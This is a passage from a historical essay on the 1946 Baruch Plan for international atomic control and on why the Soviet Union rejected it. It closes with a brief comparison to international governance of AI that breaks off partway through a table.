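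American commanders also saw reasons to give up the monopoly. In guidance written in early 1946, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued that atomic bombs worked best against countries with concentrated industries, such as the United States. They expected the American lead to "wane with the passage of time" and said Washington should use it to obtain international control before other countries had bombs. This argument for abolition was selfish, which makes it more believable. Bush and Conant, who in 1944 had expected the lead to last three or four years at most, also thought that only international agreements could provide security after that, according to *The Manhattan Project*.

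In April 1945, before anyone had tested a bomb, Groves (1945) wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that America's future would be "much safer" if it continued to lead in atomic weapons. His later demand for explicit stages influenced the order of the steps, but the idea of an international authority came from people who wanted to end national atomic weapons altogether. It is therefore wrong to claim that they designed the plan to preserve the monopoly, except during the transition, when Acheson's committee deliberately kept the United States ahead.

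### What officials would accept

The men who had to carry out the policy were more attached to the bomb. In early 1946 the Joint Chiefs advised the government not to hurry, to disclose no specialised technology until it had satisfactory safeguards, and not to exchange information on raw materials "at the present". Four months later Baruch proposed that every country begin with a survey of raw materials. The Chiefs also doubted that any great power would trust inspectors of other nationalities, and they disliked the thought of foreigners inside American factories, worries that Soviet diplomats would have recognised.

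In late May, Baruch asked seven senior officers for advice, among them Admiral William Leahy, Truman's military chief of staff. In *The Chief of Staff to the Commander in Chief*, Leahy replied that the United States should accept no limit on making bombs until inspection had been tested and found effective, and until the Allies had ratified peace treaties with their former enemies. The second condition was unrelated to atomic control. Leahy thought the bomb would help in negotiating those treaties and wanted to keep it as a source of pressure. Taken literally, his condition would have delayed any limit for decades, because the wartime Allies did not conclude a final settlement with Germany until 1990.

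In July, Truman told Baruch that the United States should keep its gun until it was sure that the rest of the world "can't arm against us", as American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* quotes him. If "can't" was taken strictly, the United States would never have disarmed, because no treaty could make rearmament impossible. Baruch himself estimated that a country that seized an international plant might have a bomb within a year. Truman did not say how sure he needed to be, and he may have meant only that other countries should not be able to arm unnoticed, which good inspection might have achieved.

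American officials discussed the question most frankly on 22 August 1946, when Baruch's team met the American officers assigned to the United Nations. According to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946), Admiral Turner pointed out that the United States had not definitely committed itself to destroying its bombs. Baruch had offered in his speech to dispose of them under the terms of a treaty, and Turner thought it "might be dangerous" that the public took this to mean destroying them. General Kenney wanted the United States to keep a stockpile in trust for a United Nations force. Hancock admitted that Baruch's team had not decided whether any bombs should exist anywhere once the control system was complete.

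The officers had serious reasons for this. General Lemnitzer argued that if no international body held any bombs, a country that secretly made a few would gain enormously. One of Baruch's aides replied that abolition would give everyone more warning, since a country that cheated would have to start from nothing. Ferdinand Eberstadt, another member of the team, did not expect other nations to accept an American stockpile. He suggested that the United States might hold the bombs first, then a United Nations force, and that they would finally be destroyed. The civilians were therefore still working towards abolition, and Hancock insisted that the United States could not make the decision alone.

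Kenney proposed that the Military Staff Committee, made up of officers from the five permanent members of the Security Council, check whether each condition for giving up the bombs had been met. He saw an advantage in "retaining the veto" this way. Eberstadt liked the idea, at least for some conditions. Baruch had told the world two months earlier that no veto should protect a violator, but his advisers were now considering one that could protect the American stockpile. The Soviet Union would have had the same veto, but no reason to use it to delay American disarmament.

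Nobody at the meeting proposed making Moscow a better offer. Hancock said that the team did not intend to compromise on basic principles. Groves wanted to conduct the talks so patiently and openly that the world would think the plan fair, whether or not the Russians were likely to accept it. If they refused, Washington could count on public support, especially from American scientists, for whatever it did next. That was a reasonable precaution, but it also made a Soviet refusal useful to Washington. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control.

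Baruch grew confident that he could hold out. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams 2005) quotes him as saying that America could get what it wanted if it insisted, because "we've got it and they haven't". In December 1946 Time reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had privately complained about American inflexibility, and that only Australia and Brazil supported his demand for an immediate vote. He then accepted a Canadian amendment to revise the wording, which the magazine called his first concession. Truman's *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch* called the final vote of ten to none a tribute to the proposal's fairness. Most of those ten governments supported the plan, but some had wanted the United States to bargain more.

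Another sign that policy was not completely fixed is a secret analysis of stopping bomb production immediately, which Richard Tolman, Baruch's scientific adviser, wrote to Hancock on 4 October 1946. According to *Weekly Document 14* (2012), Tolman warned that announcing a halt and later resuming production would seriously harm international relations. The United States did not stop production, but the post points out that the idea was still thinkable in 1946, though it soon ceased to be.

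Oppenheimer, who had worked on the policy, wrote in a 1948 article that Americans would give up their military advantage "only reluctantly", and that they longed for a world that would gladly leave them the only owners of atomic weapons. He called these wishes natural, but thought they stood in "bleak contradiction" to a plan for ending secrecy and rivalry. He also reported the official view that more modest schemes, in which nations would renounce the bomb and admit some inspectors, would increase suspicion and deprive the United States of the advantages of its head start. American officials therefore considered the loss of their lead when they rejected a compromise.

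He still put much of the blame on Moscow. He called Soviet refusal "a most essential part" of the explanation and saw little evidence that a quicker or more generous American policy would have succeeded. He criticized Washington for being preoccupied with its own plan and for not approaching Soviet leaders early enough or at a high enough level. As the plan's chief author, he had an interest in defending its aims, so his admissions about American reluctance are more credible than his praise. He added that the United States would have found many difficulties of its own if the plan had ever come close to taking effect. Because the Soviets refused it, Truman never had to decide whether to carry it out.

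The claim that American officials would accept control only on terms that kept them ahead is largely right about the transition, because they wanted to keep the bombs until a very late stage and several wanted to decide for themselves when that stage had arrived. The claim is unproven about the final stage, because Baruch's civilian advisers still expected a treaty to deal with the bombs and had not decided how it would do so.

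### The bombs at Bikini

The United States exploded the first of its two test bombs at Bikini on 1 July 1946, twelve days after Gromyko presented his draft convention, and the second on 25 July. The Navy wanted to know what atomic bombs did to warships. Planning had begun months before Baruch wrote his speech, so the tests were not a response to Gromyko.

Some Americans hoped the tests would help the talks. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Senate's committee on atomic energy, wanted foreign observers to attend. According to a press report held by the UC San Diego Library, he thought the horror of the weapon would impress the world's statesmen and that the invitation would be a gesture of goodwill. The United States did invite observers from the UNAEC's members, including the Soviet Union. But anyone impressed by the explosions would also have noticed that the bombs were American. In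 his July letter to Truman, also printed as *Proposals for Post-War International Unity*, Wallace (1946) listed the tests among the actions that made American talk of peace look like "lip service".

Shortly before the UNAEC opened, Time reported that American officials regarded the bomb as a restraint on Soviet power politics while American forces were shrinking. The army fell from more than eight million men to fewer than two million in nine months. In September 1945 Byrnes had jokingly threatened Molotov with an atomic bomb from his "hip pocket" if he kept stalling, and Molotov joked back. This evidence shows that officials were already using the bomb for diplomatic purposes, which gave them one more reason to delay giving it up, but it doesn't prove that they planned to keep the monopoly.

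### Preventive war

The United States could have tried to remain the only atomic power by attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and some Americans recommended this. Four days before Baruch's speech, Groves sent Hancock a memorandum on the future of the army that he had written in January 1946. In it he reasoned that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any country outside its firm alliances have atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them before it became dangerous. He saw an enforceable world agreement to outlaw atomic weapons as the alternative.

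Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, found the same reasoning among other officers. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, a senior member of the board that evaluated the Bikini tests, argued in a classified memorandum for a preventive war with atomic weapons. General Orvil Anderson lectured at the Air War College that destroying an enemy's air power before it attacked was really defence. In 1947 the Bikini board, chaired by Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended that the United States redefine aggression so that its forces could strike first at an enemy preparing an atomic attack. When the Joint Chiefs forwarded the report to the White House, they marked these passages for Truman's attention and called the matter a political decision, but did not argue against the recommendation.

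The most public statements came in 1950, after the Soviet Union tested its bomb and the Korean War began. In August, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews said Americans should be willing to pay "the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson then recommended preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force's chief of staff removed him from his post. Time's *Background For War* observed that Truman had "effectively, and prudently" muffled official discussion of preventive war, though the public kept talking about it.

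Truman rejected preventive war on principle, writing in his memoirs that war prevents nothing "except peace". Gentile adds that Americans had a strong tradition of not striking first, and that nobody could say what would justify an attack. A hostile speech was plainly not enough, but it was less clear whether the first Soviet bomb would be. There were also practical obstacles, since the American stockpile was still small and military planners believed that the Red Army could overrun much of Western Europe. In 1949 a military study estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but might unite the population behind its government.

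Truman's refusal is good evidence that he would not do whatever it took to keep the monopoly, but Soviet leaders could not be sure of that in advance. Between April and June 1946, while Baruch was preparing his proposal, American planners drafted four versions of a war plan code-named Pincher, which called for a prompt atomic air offensive against Soviet industry. Because these planners were choosing industrial targets, Vyshinsky's complaint that inspectors would provide a map of them had some basis, even though armed forces plan for many wars that their governments do not intend to start.

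### How long the monopoly would have lasted anyway

Whether the American plan would have prolonged the monopoly depends on how soon the Soviet Union would otherwise have built a bomb. American estimates varied widely. Williams reports that Groves expected the Soviet Union to need another ten to twenty years. The Joint Chiefs' planners, who had consulted Groves, thought a great power starting from scratch would need five to seven years if industrial countries helped it with equipment, and fifteen to twenty if they did not. They believed the real secret was engineering skill and "top notch" American management, which a rival could not easily copy.

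Officials also hoped to control the uranium. American Foreign Relations describes secret wartime agreements under which Britain and the United States divided the Belgian Congo's rich ore equally. By 1947 Washington wanted more than half so it could make more bombs, and that December Britain agreed in return for technical help. The United States was thus buying ore for its own arsenal while proposing to put the world's ore under international control.

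At the August meeting, Groves estimated that the stages would take at least five years, even if they overlapped. If a treaty had taken effect in January 1947 and every country had kept to it, the United States would have had the only atomic bombs until about January 1952. The table compares that date with the forecasts and with what happened.

| Expected date of a rival's bomb without a treaty | Effect of a five-year transition on the American monopoly |
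|---|---|
| 1947–48 (Bush and Conant) | Three to four years longer |
| 1951–53 (Joint Chiefs, with foreign help) | About the same |
| 1956–66 (Groves) | Four to fourteen years shorter |
| 1961–66 (Joint Chiefs, without foreign help) | Nine to fourteen years shorter |
| August 1949 (the actual Soviet test) | More than two years longer |

Groves expected the American monopoly to last a decade or so, which helps explain why he wanted so many guarantees before giving it up. If Truman and Baruch shared his confidence, they could also sincerely regard the plan as a sacrifice. Stalin knew how much his spies had obtained and how hard his engineers were working, so he had good reason to expect a Soviet bomb much sooner. From Moscow, the transition to international control looked like an extension of the American lead, and the Soviet test of 1949 proved that view more accurate.

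The extension of the American monopoly would have been temporary if the United States had carried out the last stage. If the process had stalled, the monopoly would have lasted as long as the treaty held back Soviet work, and several years longer unless there was already an international plant in the Soviet Union. The claim about effects is therefore the best supported of the three, and it does not depend on bad faith in Washington.

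## Historians on whether any scheme could have suited the weaker power

If the American plan would have prolonged the US atomic monopoly even with Washington acting in good faith, a better plan might have avoided this. Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted one, and their answers have depended a good deal on which government's records they could read.

### From Soviet refusal to shared blame

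In the early American version, the United States made a generous offer, the Soviet Union vetoed it and an arms race followed. The University of Groningen's *International atom control urged*, a page from a 1963 outline of American history, gives this account with some errors. It says nine of the Security Council's ten members supported the plan, but the Council had eleven members. It also says the Soviet counter-proposal had no inspection system, which was true of Gromyko's June 1946 draft but not of the plan he presented a year later.

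Nogee's *Soviet Policy towards International Control of Atomic Energy* (1961) is a book-length study of the Soviet side. Moscow's archives were closed, so Nogee relied on UN debates and published statements, which record what Soviet delegates refused but contain little evidence of why. An account based on them will tend to emphasise the refusal. A year later, though, Nogee and John Spanier argued that both sides' disarmament plans usually contained a "joker", a condition the other side was sure to reject, so that the side proposing the plan could look peaceful at no risk. Baruch's veto clause and Gromyko's three-month deadline both fit that description, whatever the two men intended.

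Historians in the 1970s and 1980s had access to many more American files and became much more critical of Washington. Barton Bernstein concluded in 1974 that neither government was willing to take the risks the other required. Zaidi and Dafoe quote his finding that American scientists in 1946 put far more energy into winning civilian control of atomic energy at home than into analysing the plans for international control. The people best able to spot the plan's faults were therefore working mostly on a different issue. Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* documents that many officials thought the atomic monopoly gave them diplomatic leverage. Larry Gerber, in 1982, treated the Baruch Plan as part of a wider attempt to build a world order on American terms.

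Even McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, blamed Washington. According to The New York Review of Books, he found that Truman had evaded the issue by handing it to the United Nations, and that no serious negotiation followed the Soviet rejection. Wu had similarly noted in 1972 that from the autumn of 1945, before Soviet diplomats had any forum in which to discuss atomic energy, American officials tried to design a workable system and gave little thought to whether Moscow would accept it.

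This evidence establishes that Washington did not try very hard to reach agreement. Historians could not tell from American files whether trying harder would have worked, because that depended on Stalin.

Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* draws on Soviet records that became available after 1991. One of its main findings, as summarised by Carnegie Corporation (1995), is that before Hiroshima neither Stalin nor Beria nor Molotov understood how much the bomb would matter in diplomacy, even though Fuchs had reported when the Americans planned to test it. After Hiroshima, Stalin gave his physicists whatever they asked for.

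Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008) combines the records of both countries. *The Nuclear Age*, Bischof's 2010 review of the book, describes how Stalin listened to Maxim Litvinov, a relatively moderate diplomat, and made concessions on international control. Stalin gave up little by doing so, because he could appear cooperative at the United Nations and still veto anything he disliked, while the bomb remained his "problem No. 1".

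In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk in Ottawa, defected with evidence of atomic spying. Craig and Radchenko argue that once newspapers reported the story the following February, it would have been "political suicide" for Truman to support any scheme that relied on trusting Moscow. Soviet spying brought the Soviet bomb closer, but it also made it harder for an American president to offer better terms. They also criticize the Americans, concluding that the Baruch Plan was never a serious proposal that Moscow might accept. That goes too far, since Baruch's own advisers were still debating in August 1946 how to get rid of the last American bombs. But Craig and Radchenko's larger conclusion does not depend on this claim. As the Times Higher Education review of *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2009) summarizes it, Stalin would have rejected any scheme that meant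 surrendering his weapons to an international authority, "whatever Washington's tactics".

### An overdetermined failure

Zaidi and Dafoe, who draw on most of these historians, call the failure "overdetermined". An outcome is overdetermined when it has more causes than it needs, so that removing one of them would not have prevented it. They list several obstacles:

- any order of stages would favour one side;
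- inspection strict enough for Washington would look like a mortal threat to Moscow;
- many American officials supported control weakly or not at all;
- Stalin was committed to his own bomb;
- the two countries trusted each other less every month;
- American policymaking was confused.

Better-informed and better-organised policymaking, they think, would probably not have produced an agreement.

As a hypothetical example, if the negotiators had faced four independent obstacles, with a 25 per cent chance of overcoming each, their chance of overcoming all four would have been about 0.4 per cent (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25). If a wiser president had removed one obstacle, the chance would have risen only to about 1.6 per cent.

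However, Zaidi and Dafoe also say that the obstacles were connected, and that the basic strategic problem helped to cause the confusion and the lack of support, which weakens the case for overdetermination. If all four obstacles came largely from one side having the bomb and the other not, removing that imbalance might have raised the chance of overcoming each to, say, 80 per cent, and the chance of agreement to about 41 per cent. Historians who ask whether a better negotiator would have succeeded are treating the obstacles as separate. Bohr's proposal to approach Moscow before anyone had a bomb was closer to removing their shared cause.

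The obstacles on the list also differ in importance. Confusion in Washington made agreement harder but could hardly have prevented it alone. Stalin's determination to have a bomb could have, and so could the American refusal to disarm before controls were working. Stalin's determination was probably the most important obstacle, but the evidence on it is the thinnest because, as Zaidi and Dafoe admit, historians have written much less about the Soviet side.

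### Five other histories

Zaidi and Dafoe suggest five changes that might have led to international control. They call these distant counterfactuals because each would have required a very different world.

International control might have suited a Soviet Union content with junior status. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Vladislav Zubok's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors "might have chosen a more accommodating course toward the United States". What the new leaders did after Stalin died in March 1953 gives some idea of what might have happened. They accepted an armistice in Korea that July and withdrew their troops from Austria in 1955, but they also tested a thermonuclear bomb five months after his death and went on building more. However, they had inherited a working arsenal, and successors in 1945 would not have had one to give up.

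Britain is a useful comparison because it was a junior partner of the United States. It voted for Baruch's report in December 1946. Goldschmidt recounts that Congress had by then cut off wartime atomic cooperation, and that the British government secretly decided the next month to make its own bomb. Britain might still have abandoned the work under a treaty it had supported. But if a close ally would not rely on the American monopoly in the meantime, a more modest Soviet government probably would not have either.

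The United States and the Soviet Union quarrelled over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran while they were discussing the bomb, and there is some evidence that Truman's cancellation of wartime aid hardened Soviet attitudes. Wu reports a hypothesis from a book on the talks by Joseph Lieberman, later a US senator, that Moscow might have felt safe enough to accept more foreign inspectors if the United States had recognised Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence. Wu adds that nobody could prove or disprove this.

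Recognising a Soviet sphere in Eastern Europe could plausibly have made inspection less threatening, since a country surrounded by friendly states has less to fear from foreigners learning where its factories are. But a buffer of Polish and Romanian territory would not have stopped American bombers or made Stalin's police more comfortable with foreigners inside the Soviet Union. The concession would also have harmed Eastern Europeans, who had no say in it, by leaving them to Stalin.

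Zaidi and Dafoe think that two countries with equal nuclear and conventional forces could more easily have reached a symmetrical bargain. Each could have given up the same thing at the same time, which would have removed much of the quarrel about stages. Later history gives this some support. Wu, writing as the two superpowers negotiated limits on their missiles, noted that the Soviet Union had been reluctant to bargain until it had roughly caught up. George Quester, whom she quotes, described Baruch's offer to Moscow as relief from a surprise American atomic attack in return for "forgoing any early moves toward nuclear equality".

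In 1946, however, the Soviet Union could have reached nuclear parity only if it built bombs or the United States gave its bombs up, and the two governments were arguing about both. Parity later produced a different kind of agreement, the treaties of 1972, which limited missiles but left each side with thousands of warheads. Limits are safer to agree on when two large arsenals are equal, because a few hidden weapons make little difference. Going to zero is still dangerous, because a side that hid a few weapons would have a monopoly if the other had none.

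**More far-sighted leaders.** Bundy found that the Americans who made the decisions of 1945 thought mostly about the immediate future. Few looked more than about ten years ahead, and many expected the United States to keep its lead for that long. A joke in wartime Washington was that the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. Stalin does not seem to have feared an arms race either. He thought he could catch up, or make up the difference with larger conventional forces.

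Leaders who foresaw tens of thousands of warheads might have accepted more risk to avoid them. According to Times Higher Education's account of Craig and Radchenko, neither side could tolerate even a 1 per cent chance that the other would cheat. Without a treaty, the chance of a Soviet bomb was close to 100 per cent, but the United States could deter its use with its own arsenal. It would have had no such deterrent if it had disarmed and the Soviets had secretly built a bomb. A far-sighted American would have had to weigh a small chance of being at Stalin's mercy against decades of mutual danger, and intelligent people could have disagreed about which was worse. Bush and Conant looked further ahead than most, and Bush still insisted on transitional stages that kept the bombs in American hands.

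The United States might have destroyed the Soviet programme or frightened Moscow into stopping it. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which Moscow would accept the Baruch Plan or lose its atomic plants to American bombs. The philosopher Bertrand Russell also wanted Washington to threaten war, as part of a plan for peace. It is hard to see how coercion could have worked early on, when the American stockpile was tiny and nobody in Washington knew where all the Soviet plants were. Byrnes's hints about the bomb had not moved Molotov in September 1945. If coercion had worked, it would have brought about international control in the way Soviet diplomats had warned about, with the United States using its lead to keep the Soviet Union from acquiring atomic weapons.

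Coercion is the only one of the five that does not require Moscow's consent. Three of the other four would have made the Soviet Union less afraid of the United States or less worried about being behind it. None of them is a change to the plan, so Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better drafting would have helped.

### Bohr's approach, before anyone had a bomb

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who advised the wartime bomb project, wanted to start much earlier. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on controlling it. In his memorandum for Roosevelt, Bohr warned of an arms race and asked for a full exchange of information, some "guarantee of common security" and cooperation among scientists. The memorandum did not cover who would inspect what, the order of the steps, or the future of the plants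 at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

Bohr's argument was about timing. He suspected, correctly, that the Soviets already knew about the project, so telling them would give away little, while saying nothing would show them that their allies were hiding something. The blogger johnw explains the next step in the argument in *The thinkability of nuclear weapons*. Once the Americans had tested a bomb, and even more once they had used one, any approach to Moscow would sound like "cooperate or else", a threat that an offer made before the test could not carry.

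Oppenheimer described Bohr's hopes in a 1964 essay in The New York Review of Books. Bohr knew that openness would be out of character for the Soviet Union, but he thought that very early consultation with an ally that had suffered invasion, and an offer of scientific and industrial cooperation, might change "the whole character of Soviet policy".

Churchill was hostile. Roosevelt seemed friendly, and Bohr left their meeting believing he had made an impression, but the main result was to make Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. In September the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and to have someone look into Bohr's activities.

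In June 1945, a group of scientists in Chicago argued in the Franck Report that the United States should demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. In the passage that Arms Control Wonk (2011) reproduces, they said the best atmosphere for an agreement would come if America could tell the world that it had such a weapon and had not used it. In September, after the bombs had fallen on Japan, Secretary of War Stimson proposed approaching Moscow directly. Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, suggests that the Cold War might never have happened if Acheson's push for international control in 1946 had succeeded. That suggestion leaves open how likely an agreement was.

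The dates are the best evidence for Bohr. In 1944 the Soviet project was still small, and no ministry, budget or reputation depended on it yet. An earlier approach could also have avoided the Soviet grievance over Hiroshima, and it would have come closer to the parity that Zaidi and Dafoe imagine. The Americans were building enormous plants in 1944 but had no bomb, so the question of who would hold the last one had not arisen.

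Yet because Stalin did not understand the bomb before Hiroshima, he might have signed away something he did not value, or he might equally have ignored Bohr's offer or concluded from it that the weapon must be worth having. Historians also report that he understood "scientific exchange" as a way to get secrets out of the Americans, and that he opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil. Bohr's scheme would have needed more openness than Baruch's. Bohr held, according to Oppenheimer as quoted by johnw, that in principle everything that might threaten the world's security had to be open to the world. Baruch wanted surveyors and inspectors with defined powers, and Stalin refused even those.

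The Americans lost an opportunity by not approaching the Soviet Union in 1944. An approach would have required little and would probably have earned some goodwill. But to produce a working system of control, it would have had to overcome the same obstacle as every later plan, which was the inspection of a closed country.

On 17 May 1948, the day the UNAEC reported its deadlock, Bohr finished a memorandum asking the American government to propose "openness on a mutual basis". He sent an open letter to the United Nations in June 1950, when both the United States and the Soviet Union had the bomb.

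### A softer plan in 1946

After the war, Washington could have improved its offer by stopping bomb production, promising an early international plant on Soviet soil, setting a date for disarming or dropping its attack on the veto. These changes would have answered particular Soviet complaints, and some would have made it more embarrassing for Moscow to refuse. Historians who have used Soviet records doubt that the changes would have stopped Stalin's programme, and nothing in the cables of 1946 suggests that he was waiting for better terms.

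According to the Rising Powers Initiative, Craig and Radchenko also argue in their book that anything short of total cooperation was useless, because the bomb was so dangerous that half-measures "would protect no one". If so, weaker inspections would have made a plan easier for Moscow to accept but less useful to Washington.

That argument depends on abolition being the only worthwhile goal. A treaty that left two countries with small arsenals, the possibility Goldschmidt saw in hindsight, could have tolerated some cheating. He admitted, though, that Moscow may have offered inspection in 1947 only because it was sure the West would refuse. Still, a soft plan had its best chance with this more modest aim, because it would have let Stalin keep his bomb. He would have needed that concession, and no American proposal included it.

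### The Soviet Union joins the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Soviet policy after 1949 offers some evidence about how much the earlier objections depended on being the weaker power. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that countries with fissile material give some of it to an international agency for peaceful use. The United Nations' *International co-operation in developing the peaceful uses of atomic energy* records Vyshinsky's response on 12 November 1954, much of which resembled his speeches of 1948. He said that no agreement should put any country or group of countries in a "privileged position" from which it could impose its will on others. He wanted the agency tied to the Security Council, and said that letting it bind members to decisions they had not accepted would be a flagrant violation of international law.

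Vyshinsky still wanted a ban on atomic weapons, but in an important shift, he said that Moscow would not make it a condition of joining the agency. When the American delegate, Henry Cabot Lodge, said he had not ruled out a link with the Security Council, Vyshinsky called this a significant step forward.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 with the Soviet Union as a founding member. Its board decides by vote, with no veto, but it reports violations to the Security Council, where the veto applies. Manuilsky had described a similar arrangement in 1948, when he accepted majority rule for inspection but insisted on unanimity for punishment. The Soviet position on voting was more than an excuse, since Moscow joined a body whose rules largely matched it.

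But the IAEA was far less demanding than the ADA. It did not own anyone's plants, and its inspectors had no authority to inspect the Soviet factories that made bombs. *The Soviet Union and the Atom*, a study of Soviet atomic aid from 1954 to 1958, found that Moscow used its membership mainly for political and psychological advantage.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was still more favourable to the Soviet Union. It allowed five countries to keep their bombs for the time being if they promised to negotiate on disarmament, and required every other member to do without them and admit inspectors. The Soviet Union, which helped to write the treaty, was one of the five, and so accepted the kind of privileged position that Vyshinsky had condemned fourteen years earlier. Goldschmidt found it curious that Soviet diplomats never pointed out that the West was now adopting the Soviet approach to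 inspection it had rejected in 1948. Moscow's earlier version had been stricter in one respect, because it covered uranium mines, which the later system left out at the request of Western producers.

This reversal is less sudden than it looks. In February 1947, while Gromyko was attacking American privilege at the Security Council, the Soviet Union and the other victors of the war signed peace treaties that forbade Bulgaria, Finland, Hungary, Italy and Romania to possess, make or test atomic weapons. The Soviet Union had no bomb, but it was already willing to support a permanent atomic inequality that favored it.

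### China, France and India

In 1963 China raised the Soviet objection against the Soviet Union itself, along with the United States and Britain. The three powers had agreed that year to stop testing atomic weapons except underground. The Chinese government, which was about a year from its first test, called the treaty "a big fraud" and said the three powers wanted to consolidate their nuclear monopoly and leave threatened countries defenceless. It proposed that all countries instead ban and destroy atomic weapons completely. Gromyko had made much the same demand in 1946, before the Soviet Union could test a weapon.

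China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised any country that had tested before 1967 as a nuclear power. China still denounced the treaty as a superpower plot, which suggests that catching up was not all that mattered to it. It joined the IAEA in 1984 and the treaty in March 1992. France, a Western democracy with its own bomb, also stayed outside the treaty until 1992, so communism does not explain the delay.

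| Country | First test | Early position | Later position | Immediate effect of joining on its own bombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1949 | Rejected the majority plan, 1946–48 | Joined the IAEA in 1957 and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 | None |
| France | 1960 | Did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 | Joined in 1992 | None |
| China | 1964 | Rejected the test ban in 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 | Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 | None |
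| India | 1974 | Rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 as discriminatory | Has not joined | It would have to give them up |

India, by contrast, tested too late to count as a nuclear power under the treaty. It has never joined, because joining would mean giving up its bombs. In all four rows, a country determined to have the weapon refused to let a treaty stop it, and accepted the rules, if at all, only once they protected its position. The Soviet Union and China were right about the monopoly when they complained of it, but in practice both dropped the complaint after they became nuclear powers themselves.

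Soviet stubbornness in 1946 looks fairly ordinary beside these cases. They suggest that a trailing power close to its own bomb will want to finish it first, and will see a treaty that freezes the existing gap as directed against it. They also suggest that catching up is not always enough, because China and France waited decades after building their own bombs to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By 1992 the Cold War was over, both had mature arsenals, and each was under pressure from the other's decision to join. Two countries that joined in the same year are too few to separate those influences.

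### Why the cases cannot settle it

The table leaves out the countries that did not build bombs. More than 180 states without bombs have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most never had a serious programme, but Sweden had one and gave it up, and South Korea abandoned its own in the 1970s under pressure from the United States, which also protected it. Anyone who studied only the countries that built bombs would conclude that trailing powers never give up their programmes. The Soviet Union differed from Sweden and South Korea because its main enemy was the leading power, and very few countries have been in that position.

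The Soviet and Chinese refusals are also weaker evidence than two independent cases would be, because China partly followed the Soviet example. Chinese leaders had watched the Soviet Union refuse control, build a bomb and gain respect. They had also learned what it meant to depend on another country's bomb, since Moscow had promised to help them build their own and withdrew the offer in 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that 1946 is in some ways a single observation, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how people at the time formed beliefs and made choices, and giving less weight to the failure of the talks. That is sensible, but it is harder to do for Moscow than for Washington, because Stalin made the decisions and rarely recorded his reasons, while American officials wrote long memoranda to one another.

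The treaties that the Soviet Union and China eventually joined also required much less of them than Baruch's plan would have. Neither had to hand over a mine or a reactor, or open its bomb factories to inspectors. Historians therefore cannot infer from their accession whether either would have accepted Baruch's terms once it had the bomb, still less whether Stalin would have accepted fairer terms before he had it. No leading power has yet offered its main rival a treaty that sets a date for giving up its own weapons and puts working controls in place on both sides by then.

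## The same objection to international control of AI

People who write about governing artificial intelligence (AI) often return to the 1946 talks because they face a similar problem. The United States, home of the leading AI companies, is again the leading power, and China now trails it.

### How AI writers use the case

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their history with AI in mind and drew nine lessons from it. Several are about politics. For example, a frightening technology can turn a radical proposal into official policy, and such proposals may need the support of people who care mainly about national power. Two lessons bear directly on the Soviet objection: it is hard to agree on a workable scheme, and a state that tries to cooperate risks falling behind strategically and technologically.

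*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that the two technologies are too different, but Hatz answers that it can still supply useful concepts, provide warnings about approaches that failed, and make ambitious proposals respectable. This test is easy to pass, because an analogy can teach something even if it fits badly. The warnings are still useful, and Hatz's main example of one is the Baruch Plan.

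That example comes from a 2025 RAND report by Boudreaux and colleagues, which Hatz summarises. They conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will see any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead as unfair. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they think became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

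The contrast holds for the superpowers. But the treaty also locked in an advantage, and India rejected it for that reason. It succeeded because it favoured both of the two strongest states, so the precedent suggests a bargain between the United States and China at the expense of everyone else.

Shorter accounts of the 1946 Baruch Plan can leave very different impressions. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, which wants limits on AI, describes a plan for "the complete nuclear disarmament of the US" and a ban on atomic weapons everywhere. The forum post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* describes intrusive inspections in return for "a pinky promise" that the United States would eventually disarm. Both descriptions are fair, but the first omits the order of the steps, which was a large part of Moscow's objection. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from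 the Atomic Age* (2025) argues that the United States needs clear federal rules to secure its leadership in AI, an aim much like the one Soviet diplomats saw in the Baruch Plan.

### How AI differs from atomic energy

Zaidi and Dafoe list seven differences between the technologies. The table gives six of them, with an inference in the last column about how each affects the trailing power's objection.

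| | Atomic energy in the 1940s | AI | Effect on the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | Governments | Mostly private firms | Mixed |
| Secrecy | Heavy | Much of the research is public | Weaker, because there is less to reveal |
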